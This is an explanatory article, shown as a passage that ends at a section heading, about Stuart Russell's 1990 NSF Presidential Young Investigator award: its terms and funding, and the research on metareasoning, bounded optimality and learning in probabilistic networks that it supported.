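# Stuart Russell's 1990 NSF Presidential Young Investigator Award at UC Berkeley

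## The award, its terms and its amount

In 1990 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, gave a Presidential Young Investigator (PYI) award to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Stuart Russell*, a biographical page from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), he earned a first-class degree in physics at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty. The award supported research into how a machine should decide when it lacks the time or computing power to work out the best decision, and how a learning program can use knowledge that people already have.

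Russell later became well known for his work on AI safety, the problem of making sure that powerful AI systems act in people's interests. NSF made the 1990 award for basic research in artificial intelligence, not for safety work, and the official abstract contains nothing about the dangers of AI or about machines learning what people want. Judging how far the early research led to his later safety work requires knowing what NSF paid for and on what terms.

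### The rules of the programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) set up the PYI programme in 1983 and made the first awards in 1984. The Scientist's *Government Briefs*, a news column from the programme's fifth year, described its purpose as keeping new PhDs from leaving universities for industry. The official aims were a little wider. The 1990 programme announcement, quoted in an NSF retrospective on its awards to young faculty, included meeting the demand for highly qualified scientists and engineers and encouraging partnership between researchers, their universities, private companies and the federal government.

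Universities could nominate any number of researchers for the award, but researchers could not apply themselves. A nominee had to have received a PhD within the previous six years and could not have held a tenure-track post (a junior professorship that leads to a decision about permanent employment) for more than four. Russell received his doctorate in 1986, well within the six-year limit. If he went to Berkeley straight from Stanford, the four-year limit made 1990 close to the last year in which he could have won.

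NSF paid each recipient a base of $25,000 a year for up to five years. It also offered to match, dollar for dollar, up to $37,500 a year that the recipient raised from industry, non-profit organisations or state and local government. NSF could therefore pay at most $62,500 a year, and a recipient who drew the full amount had at least $100,000 a year including the outside gifts. Universities often announced the $100,000 figure, as the University of California, San Diego did in a press release about its own three winners in the same year as Russell (UCSD, 1990).

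Recipients had considerable freedom in how they used the money. The journalist Jeffrey Mervis called the grants "no-strings-attached" in *NSF Carves Out Elite Fellowship From Existing Faculty Awards*, and the NSF retrospective groups the programme with fellowships that give recipients considerable latitude in planning their research. NSF was funding a person more than a project, as its abstract for Thomas Dean's award shows. Dean, an AI researcher at Brown University, won the award a year before Russell, and the abstract mentions a best-paper prize and praises his talent for research management and technical writing.

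The matching rule limited some of that freedom, because up to three-fifths of the federal money depended on finding a sponsor, and sponsors had their own interests. According to The Scientist's column, engineers and other applied scientists did well under this arrangement, while mathematicians had trouble persuading companies to contribute. NSF came close to conceding the point in its retrospective, which notes that a later fellowship without a matching requirement let recipients follow their chosen interests whether or not other funding was available.

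### What Russell proposed to study

The abstract in the National Science Foundation's record of Russell's award covers two lines of research. The first is optimal decision making under resource constraints, described there as "the theory of bounded rationality", and the second is the control of bias in programs that learn concepts in "probabilistic domains". Special emphasis is given to building background knowledge into neural networks, which are learning systems made of many simple connected units. Russell was to apply the work to how simulated and physical robots learn to move an arm and plan a path, and to how designers should organise a robot's control system. According to the abstract, the work on bounded rationality and utility theory might also be useful in other areas of decision making.

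Utility theory is the oldest of these ideas and the others lean on it. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better ones. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what its action will lead to, the theory tells it to weigh each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. The total is the expected utility of the action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

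Here *a* is an action, *s* ranges over the outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*s*) is the outcome's utility. A rational agent, in this sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a robot arm might be able to reach for a cup by a short path close to an obstacle or by a longer, slower path that is safe. If the short path succeeds nine times in ten, for a utility of 100, and otherwise ends in a collision, for a utility of −50, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85. If the safe path has a utility of 80, the arm should take the short one. If the chance of a collision rises to one in five, the short path's expected utility falls to 70, and the arm should take the safe path.

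The calculation leaves out the effort of calculating. A real robot has to estimate those probabilities on a processor of limited speed while the world around it keeps changing. Suppose the robot is unsure which path is better, the two differ by only 5 units, and a proper check would take long enough to lower the value of either path by 10. The robot then does better to move at once on a rough guess, even if the guess is wrong. Bounded rationality is the study of how to make good decisions with limited time, memory or computing power. NSF was already supporting closely related work by Russell, on choosing which computations are worth carrying out, through a separate grant, IRI-8903146.

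The other half of the abstract concerns learning. "Concept induction" means inferring a general rule from particular examples, but examples alone never determine the rule. Infinitely many curves pass through any five points on a graph, so a program that has to predict a sixth must prefer some curves to others before it sees the data, for example straight lines to wavy ones. These preferences are its inductive bias. A learner needs some bias to do more than memorise its examples, but with a bad one it will go wrong however many examples it gets. Controlling the bias means choosing these preferences deliberately.

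Bias matters more in probabilistic domains, where the same observation can go with different outcomes, so a rule that fits every example has probably fitted some chance variation too. Background knowledge is one legitimate source of bias. For example, an engineer who knows the lengths of a robot arm's segments can build the geometry into a learning system, so that it only has to learn the friction and wear. Both halves of the abstract are about agents that fall short of the ideal, either because they cannot compute everything or because they have not seen everything.

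The award did not bind Russell to the work described in its abstract, so the abstract is best read as a statement of what he intended to work on in 1990. It cannot show which papers the money supported.

### How much it came to

The award ran from 1 August 1990 to 31 January 1997, and its total on record is $262,500. Howard Moraff managed it as NSF programme officer. Papers credit the award as IRI-9058427, but later databases list it as IIS-9058427, after the present name of the division responsible, Information and Intelligent Systems.

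These figures come from Grantome, a website that republishes federal grant data. The National Science Foundation's *Award Search Overview* says the agency's own public database starts in 1989, so the original entry should be there. ITIF's biography confirms the year of the award but gives no sum. The $262,500 may be what NSF committed and not exactly what Berkeley spent. The NSF retrospective left out the funding figures in one of the agency's internal databases because they reflected planned spending more than money actually paid out, though that was a different database and a different set of awards.

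Under the programme's rules, five years of NSF funding could range from $125,000, at the base rate of $25,000 a year, to $312,500, at the federal maximum of $62,500 a year. Russell's total of $262,500 was $137,500 more than the base. If it included no supplements, which are extra sums that NSF sometimes adds to a grant for a particular purpose, all of that $137,500 was matching money. This averages $27,500 a year, or 73% of the $37,500 that NSF would have matched. Because NSF matched outside donations dollar for dollar, donors would then have given at least $137,500 too, bringing the whole package to at least $400,000.

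That last step is an inference from the rules. The award record lists no donors and no breakdown of the total, so it does not show whether the outside money arrived or who gave it.

PYI awards lasted five years at most, but this one is recorded as lasting six and a half. The record contains no explanation. Most likely, NSF gave the university extra time to spend money it had already granted, as agencies often do. Russell's award was not unusual in running long. Dean's ran for five years and eleven months, and Neurotree, a website that traces academic careers, lists the PYI award of Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher then at MIT, as running from 1991 to 1998. If NSF had kept paying the base for the full six and a half years, the base would come to $162,500 and the matching money to only $100,000, but nothing in the programme's rules provided for that.

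Two other awards from the same NSF division give a rough idea of how Russell's compares.

| Recipient | University | Recorded total | Recorded dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | $262,500 | August 1990 to January 1997 |
| Terrance Boult | Columbia | $216,495 | August 1990 to July 1994 |
| Thomas Dean | Brown | $207,500 | August 1989 to June 1995 |

Dean's research was close to Russell's and included planning under time pressure. Subtracting five years of the base from Dean's total leaves $82,500. Boult worked on computer vision, and the NSF record of his award covers only four years. His remainder is $91,495 if NSF paid the base for five years and $116,495 if it paid for four. Russell's remainder of $137,500 is larger than Dean's and larger than Boult's in either case. Three awards are too few to show what was typical, and the comparison is not a ranking by NSF, because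 every recipient was entitled to the same base. If the totals contain no supplements, they differ mostly because the researchers raised different amounts elsewhere.

### Criticism and replacement

The programme was in some trouble by the time Russell joined it. NSF had planned on 200 awards a year, but it could pay for only half that many in 1986, and a tight budget limited it to 148 in 1988. Costs built up because each year's winners were funded for five years. With 200 new awards a year and every recipient drawing the full match, the programme would have cost $62.5 million a year. It came under review in 1990, and critics questioned whether it was the best use of NSF's money when budgets were short.

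NSF replaced the Presidential Young Investigator programme the following year. According to the agency, there were too many Presidential Young Investigators for the prestige that the word "Presidential" implied. In Mervis's more political account, more than 1,400 people had received the grants by then, and White House officials had decided that the programme was too large. Mary Clutter, an assistant director of NSF, told Mervis that President George H. W. Bush wanted to be more personally involved than his predecessor had been. The two accounts are compatible, and neither mentions the quality of the funded research.

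Two programmes replaced the Presidential Young Investigator awards, as Stanford News Service (1991) announced to Stanford's faculty in September 1991. The NSF Young Investigator awards kept the same base amount and matching limit but dropped "Presidential" from the title. The new Presidential Faculty Fellowships went to only 30 people a year, with the White House making the final choice, and paid each fellow up to $100,000 annually without requiring a sponsor.

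Within a few years, a government-wide presidential honour replaced the fellowships, and the Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) programme replaced the Young Investigator awards. CAREER began in fiscal year 1995, and researchers apply to it themselves. As of 2026, it is still NSF's main award for new faculty; *13 UT Faculty Members Receive NSF CAREER Awards* (UT News, 2026) reports the latest winners at the University of Texas at Austin. Under the current rules, set out in *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)* (National Science Foundation, 2022), NSF makes about 500 awards a year, each worth at least $400,000 over five years, and applicants may not offer voluntary contributions towards the cost.

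## Choosing which computations are worth doing

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so the next six moves, three by each player, can go nearly two billion ways. A chess program cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to choose which ones to examine. In the 1980s, programs usually searched every line to a fixed depth. They scored the positions they reached with a quick formula, called an evaluation function, and assumed that each player would pick the best move for them by those scores. A refinement called alpha-beta search skips lines that provably cannot affect the result, but it still searches an obvious recapture as deeply as a difficult sacrifice.

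Between 1988 and 1991, Russell and his collaborator Eric Wefald published a method that uses decision theory for metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. A chess player, for example, uses ordinary reasoning to choose an opening move and metareasoning to decide whether that choice deserves ten minutes' thought.

The statistician I. J. Good had already defined the standard that such a method should meet. As Schut and Wooldridge (2002) recount in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, a review of the field, Good distinguished "type I" rationality, the ordinary maximising of expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which also accounts for the time and effort spent deliberating. A player who takes an hour to find the best move does better by the type I standard than one who finds the second-best move in a minute,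 but under type II the comparison depends on what else the player could have done with the extra time. Good's definition doesn't include a procedure for achieving type II rationality, and Russell and Wefald wanted one that a program could run.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated a computation as an action in the same sense as moving a piece. In a game-playing program, one such action might be to take a position already under consideration and look one move further. The program starts with a rough estimate of how good each available move is, and so with a current favourite. It then proceeds as follows:

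1. For each computation it could do next, it estimates how the result might change its estimates of the moves.
2. It works out how much better its chosen move would be on average, given that it might switch to a new favourite.
3. It subtracts the cost of the time that the computation would take.
4. It runs the computation with the highest net value and updates its estimates.
5. When no computation has a positive net value, it stops and plays the favourite.

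Suppose the favourite is move 1, and *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ are the program's estimates of its *n* moves after it has carried out computation *S*. In a slightly simplified notation, the value of the computation is

V(*S*) = E[max(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)] − E[*u*₁] − TC(*S*)

Here E is the expected value over the possible results, and TC(*S*) is the cost of the time. The first term is the expected utility of choosing after the computation, and the second is that of keeping the old favourite regardless of the result. Their difference is the benefit of computing.

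In an example with invented numbers, a program is choosing between move A, with an estimated value of 50, and move B, with an estimated value of 46. It can carry out any of three computations, each of which takes time worth 0.5 on the same scale.

| Computation | Possible new estimates | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long look at B | B rises to 58 (chance 1/4) or falls to 42 (chance 3/4) | 1/4 × (58 − 50) = 2 | 1.5 |
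| Look at A | A rises to 56 or falls to 44 (chance 1/2 each) | 1/2 × (46 − 44) = 1 | 0.5 |
| Quick look at B | B rises to 49 or falls to 43 (chance 1/2 each) | 0 | −0.5 |

In each row, the possible new estimates average out to the current one, because if more computation would raise the estimate of B on average, the program should have raised it already. A computation is useful only if it could change which move the program plays. The long look at B helps only if B overtakes A, and the look at A helps only if the estimate of A falls below that of B. The quick look at B would make the estimate of B more accurate, but the program would play A in either case, so the time spent on it would be wasted.

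The program therefore takes the long look at B. Afterwards, either B leads by 58 to 50 or A leads by 50 to 42. Either way, neither of the other computations can close the gap of 8. The net value of looking at A has fallen from 0.5 to −0.5, so the program stops computing and makes its move.

Earlier methods of selective search did not link computations to decisions in this way. In *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, an MIT master's thesis, Frank (1994) describes one that concentrated on proving a single move better than all the others. When several moves are equally good, that method wastes time trying to separate them. Frank credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled rule for when to stop searching.

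### The simplifying assumptions

The formula needs simplifying before a program can use it. One simplification is to assume that the loss from delay depends only on how long a computation takes, not on which action the program chooses. This is reasonable for chess played on a clock, but less so for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of an approaching car, because crossing gets worse by the second while waiting does not. Schut and Wooldridge state that the assumption requires the best action to stay the same while the agent thinks.

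Statistics on past computations can supply the probabilities of the new estimates. Russell and Wefald gathered such statistics for the board game Othello.

A harder problem is that a computation's value can depend on the ones that follow it. A first look at a move may settle nothing but still be worthwhile because it prepares for a second. Judging it properly would mean considering everything the program might compute afterwards, which the time available does not allow. Russell and Wefald made their program "meta-greedy", which means it compares only single next steps. Under their single-step assumption, it also values each step as if it were the last one before it moves.

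Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) used this assumption for game playing but also showed it to be "untenable in general". A variation on the example shows why. Suppose the opponent has two strong replies to B, each of which would hold B to 46. Examining either reply further would change its figure to 56 or 36, with equal chances. Examining only one can never make B the better choice, because the opponent can still play the other, so the single-step value is zero even before subtracting the value of the time used. If the program examines both, there is one chance in four that both figures rise to 56. B would then beat A by 6, so the expected benefit is 1.5, while the time used is worth at most 1. The two computations are therefore worth doing together, but a program that makes the single-step assumption would do neither.

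Frank considered this a fundamental weakness because the program stopped searching as soon as no single step could change its choice, even if two steps together could. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later designed a game-playing method that does not rely on the single-step assumption.

### The Othello matches

Russell and Wefald tested their game-playing algorithm, MGSS\*, against alpha-beta search at Othello. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so any difference in their results came from which positions they examined. Russell and Wefald reported in 1989 that MGSS\* "soundly beats" its opponent while expanding significantly fewer nodes. A node is a position in the tree of possible continuations, and expanding it means generating the positions one move later. MGSS\* could ignore any node if no change in its value could alter the preferred move.

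Russell gave match figures for an improved version, MGSS2, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). The original algorithm generated all the replies to a position at once. MGSS2 generates them one at a time, so it can abandon a move once it finds a reply that refutes it. It also accounts for the replies it has not examined. If it has examined six of an opponent's ten replies, the strongest of those six sets an upper limit on the position's value to the program. The true value is probably a little lower, since one of the other four may be stronger. Russell derived a formula for the expected value of such a partly examined position and used it to decide whether examining a seventh reply was worth the time.

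| Opponent | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta to depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta to depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The games began from random positions, and the programs took turns playing black. For each match, Russell adjusted the penalty for time so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, which makes the node counts more informative than the wins. MGSS2 used about a fifth as many nodes as the shallower search and about a sixtieth as many as the deeper one. The wins alone are weak evidence, since a program no better than its opponent would win at least six of eight games about one time in seven. Russell called the results preliminary.

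A metareasoning program spends more time on each node, however, because it has to estimate values before it expands anything. Frank accepted that MGSS\* played much better than alpha-beta for a given number of nodes. But its running time grew faster than the size of the tree, and he judged it not really competitive on time. He also objected that MGSS\* modelled its uncertainty carefully while searching but did not use it when picking a move. MGSS2 had already partly fixed this by using expected values where MGSS\* took plain maximums and minimums.

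### Metareasoning takes time too

The slow running time points to a fundamental problem, which is that estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. Frank describes the paradox that "it can be a bad decision to try to make a very good decision". A fully rational program would first have to work out whether the estimate was worth making, then whether working that out was worth the time, and so on without end.

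MGSS\* stops the regress by using a fixed formula, without calculating whether the formula is worth evaluating. This is sensible if the formula takes little time to evaluate and the computations it chooses between take much longer, but the designer has to make that judgement because the theory does not supply it. Russell did not expect such formulas to be available for most real problems. He wrote that deriving the ones for Othello had been strenuous at times, and that elsewhere a program might have to learn what a type of computation is worth by checking how much its decisions actually improved. Learning moves much of the computation to a time when there is no deadline, but it leaves open how much learning to do.

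Russell and Wefald set out their approach at length in the book *Do the Right Thing*. The publisher's description of the book suggests another solution, which is to treat rationality as a property of programs and their behaviour over time rather than of individual decisions. Russell developed this idea as bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run, however much metareasoning that program contains.

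### Who paid for it

The separate NSF grant for this research, IRI-8903146, provided $302,014 from August 1989 to July 1992, more than the recorded total of the PYI award in less than half the time. According to the NSF abstract, the approach was "to treat computations as actions" and to choose between them with decision theory. Russell planned to extend it from games to problems such as robot motion planning. He also meant to study how a program could compile the results of slow metareasoning into quick rules, so that the time spent on it would be spread over many later problems.

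The research was older than either grant. Russell and Wefald presented a paper on decision-theoretic search at a symposium on computer game-playing in 1988, and the grant's abstract already describes the approach as successful in game playing. MGSS\* and a conference version of *Principles of Metareasoning*, their general account of the theory, followed in 1989. Wefald died that year, according to the library catalogue entry for *Do the Right Thing*. The PYI award began in August 1990, so it cannot have funded the original ideas or Wefald's work on them.

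The best-known statements of the theory, the journal version of *Principles of metareasoning* and the book, came out after that date, in 1991. Both grants were running then, so the dates do not show whether either one supported the final writing. An acknowledgement of IRI-9058427 in the article or the book would tie that work to the PYI award, but their subject alone suggests the other grant.

### Use in current research

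The value of a computation has become a practical question again with reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), which cites the 1991 article, reports that these models fail to ration their computation across questions. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking by such models as a failure of metareasoning and adds a controller that reassesses during reasoning whether continuing is worth the cost. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly chooses which work to do next outperformed direct control in tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks. Other researchers have revised the classical assumptions. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model of planning that counts the later computations a step makes possible, which the single-step assumption leaves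 out. The classical theory also assumes that the value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) finds that this assumption fails for agents built on language models, because extra computation can leave them worse off.

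## The research that credits the award

Researchers usually list the grants that supported them in a footnote or closing note. An author who names IRI-9058427, the number of Russell's PYI award, is saying that the award helped pay for the work, perhaps by covering a student's wages, a month of salary or a trip to a conference. The note does not show how much of the work the award paid for, or whether the work would have happened without it.

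At least two of Russell's papers from the 1990s credit the award. One is about bounded rationality and the other is about learning with prior knowledge, the two halves of the NSF abstract.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell credited the PYI award, the earlier metareasoning grant IRI-8903146, a third NSF grant (IRI-9211512), a British visiting fellowship and the NEC Research Institute. His coauthor Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist at Cornell, credited her own NSF grant. They also wrote that many of the early ideas came from discussions with Eric Wefald, so those ideas, like the work on metareasoning, were older than the award.

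### Four kinds of rationality

Russell and Subramanian illustrated their theory with a machine that sorts mail. It scans the postcode on each letter and must send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. They distinguished four standards for judging such a machine.

Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, given what the agent has observed so far. A perfectly rational mail-sorting machine may still misread a smudged postcode, but it makes the best guess the moment the letter appears. No real machine can do this, because working out the best guess takes time.

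A program is calculatively rational if it eventually produces the answer that would have been right when it began calculating. A mail sorter could meet this standard and still jam on every letter by deciding too slowly. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers had mostly worked with this standard, then relied on shortcuts and trial and error to make programs fast enough to use.

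Russell and Wefald's metareasoning was meant to approximate metalevel rationality, which means finding the best combination of computations and action for each decision. Finding that combination is often harder than solving the original decision problem.

Bounded optimality is a property of the whole program, which must be the best that the machine can run in its environment. Any time the program spends on metareasoning counts against it automatically, because it delays the machine's actions. In symbols, the best program is

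*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run

where *M* is the machine, *E* is the set of environments it may face, weighted by their probabilities, and V is the average utility of what happens when *M* runs *l* in them. "Argmax" means the program that makes V as large as possible. The utility function comes from the designer, and the program need not contain any representation of it.

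A best program always exists under this definition. The sorter's memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and each would achieve some average score on the mail the machine receives, so at least one must have the highest score. Perfect rationality, by contrast, may require behaviour that no program on that machine can produce.

Knowing that a best program exists does not identify it, however. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one must play the best tournament chess the computer is capable of. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" which one, and began with a much simpler kind of machine.

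### Finding the best program

The simple machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality (the expected utility of acting on its answer). In the mail sorter, these are neural networks of different sizes, and the larger ones are slower but more accurate. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the machine acts on the answer of the best procedure it has completed.

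If the deadline is known in advance, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that reduction. Running a quicker procedure first would gain nothing in either case, since the designer already knows how long the machine should run.

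An uncertain deadline changes this. Russell and Subramanian gave an example with three procedures: one takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine receives a signal when the deadline arrives.

Suppose the machine runs all three in order. The quick procedure finishes at 2 seconds and the medium one at 7. The slow one would need until 14, so it never finishes. There is a 20% chance that the deadline comes before any answer is ready, a 50% chance that only the quick answer is ready, and a 30% chance that the medium one is ready too. The program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of each procedure on its own.

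| Program | Answers ready at | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Quick procedure alone | 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| Medium procedure alone | 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Slow procedure alone | 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.25 |

The most accurate procedure is not the best choice, because it has only a 30% chance of finishing. The sequence only ties with the medium procedure here, but it would beat any procedure run alone if the quick procedure's quality were changed slightly, to 0.3. The sequence would then be worth 0.30, and no procedure run alone would be worth more than 0.25.

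With many procedures, checking every sequence would take too long. Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. If a worse procedure follows a better one, the machine will never use the worse answer, so the designer can delete that procedure and let the later ones finish sooner. With 40 procedures this still leaves about a trillion sequences, so they gave an algorithm that builds the best sequence from the best shorter ones. For 40 procedures taking 1 to 40 seconds, the algorithm needs on the order of a million steps.

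They tested the method on a simulated mail sorter with 40 networks of this kind. They assumed that a network's accuracy rises quickly with running time and then levels off, reaching 59% at one second, 83% at two and 99% at five. The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better without extra hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the gaps between letters became more irregular, because a machine that already has a rough answer loses less when the next letter comes early.

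These calculations assume that the designer knows how good each procedure is. Russell and Subramanian also considered a designer who has to learn the procedures and estimate their qualities from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. Since the guarantees on learning are statistical, the bound holds only with high probability.

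### A program for any deadline

A slightly faster chip or a different pattern of arrivals can change which program is strictly bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It is modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms by the growth of their running time, ignoring constant factors. A program meets the standard if, for some fixed number *k*, it does at least as well on a machine *k* times faster as any rival does on the original machine. In the version they used, this must hold for the worst case in every sufficiently complex environment. If *k* is small, the program is basically sound and only needs faster hardware.

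They then built a "universal" program that meets this standard whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. In the three-procedure example, it does nothing in the first round, runs the quick procedure in the next two, and then runs the slow one.

The repetition wastes only a limited amount of time. Suppose the deadline is 5 seconds. The 8-second round is certain to produce an answer at least as good as the best 5-second program could give, and the rounds through that one take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times faster finishes them in at most 3.75 seconds. The same reasoning works for any deadline, because the first round that is long enough lasts less than twice the deadline, and the rounds through that one total less than four times the deadline.

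On the faster machine, the universal program has the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow one after 2.75. With the uniform deadline, it is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of that improvement comes from the hardware, since a program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would be worth about 0.58. The universal program is worth 0.03 less because it is designed without knowing the deadline's distribution.

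The universal program also needs a stopping condition. A signal at the deadline is enough, but when delay instead reduces the value of the result, the designer must supply a target quality at which the program should act.

### How far the idea went

Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had "exhibited only very simple agents" and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs. Their sorter treats each letter as a separate problem and does not learn while it works. Their general definition covers every program the machine can run, but the theorems concern only the best sequence of procedures supplied in advance. A cleverer program might, for example, use a quick network's answer to decide which slow network to run next.

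They claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in practice, that designers can construct provably optimal programs, and that AI as a whole can usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality. The simple agents support the second claim. They wrote that the third "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Years later, Russell told a general audience in *Defining Intelligence* that researchers could make progress with the same strategy, starting with very restricted machines and environments and finding the best possible program for each.

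The term predates 1995. Eric Horvitz, another AI researcher, used it in 1987 for optimising the usefulness of computation under limited resources. His list of work on the subject, *Bounded optimality*, includes "Computational Rationality", a 2015 *Science* article he wrote with Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum, which presents the approach as a common framework for studying brains, minds and machines.

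People who study human thinking have used bounded optimality as a fairer standard of reasoning. An essay published by Edge, an online forum for scientists, suggests that people may look irrational partly because psychologists compare them with an ideal that no real agent could reach. A decision to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path, for example, is not much use if it takes too long. The essay credits AI researchers with developing bounded optimality as the better standard.

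It is harder to apply to people than to a mail sorter, though. An engineer can look up the speed and memory of a chip, but a psychologist has to infer the mind's limits from the same behaviour those limits are supposed to explain. Almost any mistake looks optimal if the researcher can choose the limits afterwards, so the explanation is convincing only with independent evidence for those limits.

### Learning with a known structure

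The other paper, *Adaptive Probabilistic Networks with Hidden Variables* (Binder, Koller and colleagues, 1997), relates to the learning half of the abstract. It covers how a program can learn from incomplete data when an expert has already told it which things influence which. Russell was one of the four authors, and the acknowledgement credits the PYI award for his work only, alongside an Army research programme and a Miller Professorship at Berkeley. The journal received the paper in July 1996 and accepted it in January 1997, the month the award ended.

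A probabilistic network, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that usually represent direct influence. In a medical example, arrows run from smoking to lung cancer and from lung cancer to the result of an X-ray. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. There is no arrow from smoking to the X-ray because, once a doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, smoking provides no further information about the result.

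The missing arrows are a form of prior knowledge. Each one rules out a direct connection, so the program has fewer probabilities to learn. Experts can often say which causes lead to which effects but find it much harder to give exact probabilities. Binder and colleagues therefore relied on the expert for the arrows and had the program learn the probabilities.

Some of the variables may be hidden, meaning that the data do not include their values. For example, a doctor may never learn for certain which disease a patient had. Binder and colleagues showed why leaving such variables out can be a mistake. In their example, three input variables influence one hidden variable, which influences three output variables. The hidden variable has two possible values and the others have three each.

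With the hidden variable in place, the network has 45 independent parameters, which are the probabilities that the program must learn:

- Each input needs two numbers, since its third probability follows from the other two. That makes 6.
- The hidden variable needs one number for each of the 27 combinations of inputs, which makes 27.
- Each output needs two numbers for each of the two hidden values, which makes 12 for all three.

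Without the hidden variable, the outputs depend directly on all the inputs and on one another. They then need 54, 162 and 486 numbers, which, with the 6 for the inputs, makes 708. A table with no structure, listing every combination of the six observed variables, would need 728, so removing the hidden variable loses nearly all the savings from the expert's knowledge.

### How the program learns

The program starts with random probabilities and adjusts them to make the observed data as likely as possible. To do this it needs the gradient, which shows how much the likelihood would change if each probability rose slightly. Binder and colleagues proved that the gradient has a simple form. If *w* is the probability that a variable takes a certain value when its parents take certain values, then each case in the data contributes

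P(that value and those parent values | the case) / *w*

to the gradient of the logarithm of the likelihood. The numerator is how probable it is, given everything observed in the case, that the variable and its parents had those values. Standard software for probabilistic networks already calculates this when it draws conclusions from evidence. The calculation of the gradient is called local because each variable needs only this result for itself and its parents, together with its own table.

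For example, suppose the network currently gives smokers who have never worked in a coal mine a 0.3 chance of emphysema, a lung disease. One such patient has no recorded diagnosis, but the other symptoms raise the network's estimate to 0.6. The contribution for "emphysema" is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and for "no emphysema" it is 0.4 / 0.7, about 0.57. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the program subtracts the average of the two contributions from each, leaving about +0.71 and −0.71. With a step size of 0.01, the 0.3 rises to about 0.307 and the 0.7 falls to about 0.693. The program adds up the contributions from all the cases before taking each step and stops when no small change would improve the fit.

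This method can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. For each set of training data, Binder and colleagues ran it from five random starting settings and kept the network that best predicted that data.

### How much the structure helped

The larger experiment used a model of car insurance with 27 variables, such as the driver's age, driving skill and the cost of any claims. Twelve were hidden, and the task was to predict three kinds of claim cost. Binder and colleagues measured the error in the predicted probabilities.

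Given the correct structure, the program reached an error of about 2.0 after roughly 500 cases. A network without the hidden variables needed about 200,000 cases to do as well. Ordinary neural networks quickly reached an error of about 2.2 and then improved very slowly. They had learned the most obvious pattern, that most people never make a claim, but missed the subtler ones.

Binder and colleagues pointed out that the comparison with neural networks was not "fair", because only their own program had received the structure. They also generated the data from the same network whose structure they gave the program, so its prior knowledge was exactly right. A real expert will get some arrows wrong, and the experiment does not show how much of the advantage would then remain.

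They also showed how to build in more detailed knowledge. If several diseases can each cause a fever independently, for example, the program can learn one number for each disease instead of one for every combination of diseases. In a network for diagnosing why a car will not start, this cut the number of parameters from 59 to 22, and the program again learned faster.

The research fits the abstract's plan to control bias in "probabilistic domains", because the arrows determine which patterns the learner can represent. It departs from the plan to build background knowledge into neural networks, which Binder and colleagues doubted would work in any simple form. The connections in an ordinary neural network describe fixed calculations rather than probabilities, and networks with few connections and many layers were very hard to train at the time. Russell kept the aim of using prior knowledge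 but changed the kind of network. He had pursued that aim before the award, publishing work in 1987 on stating a learner's bias explicitly.

### Other papers and the missing robots

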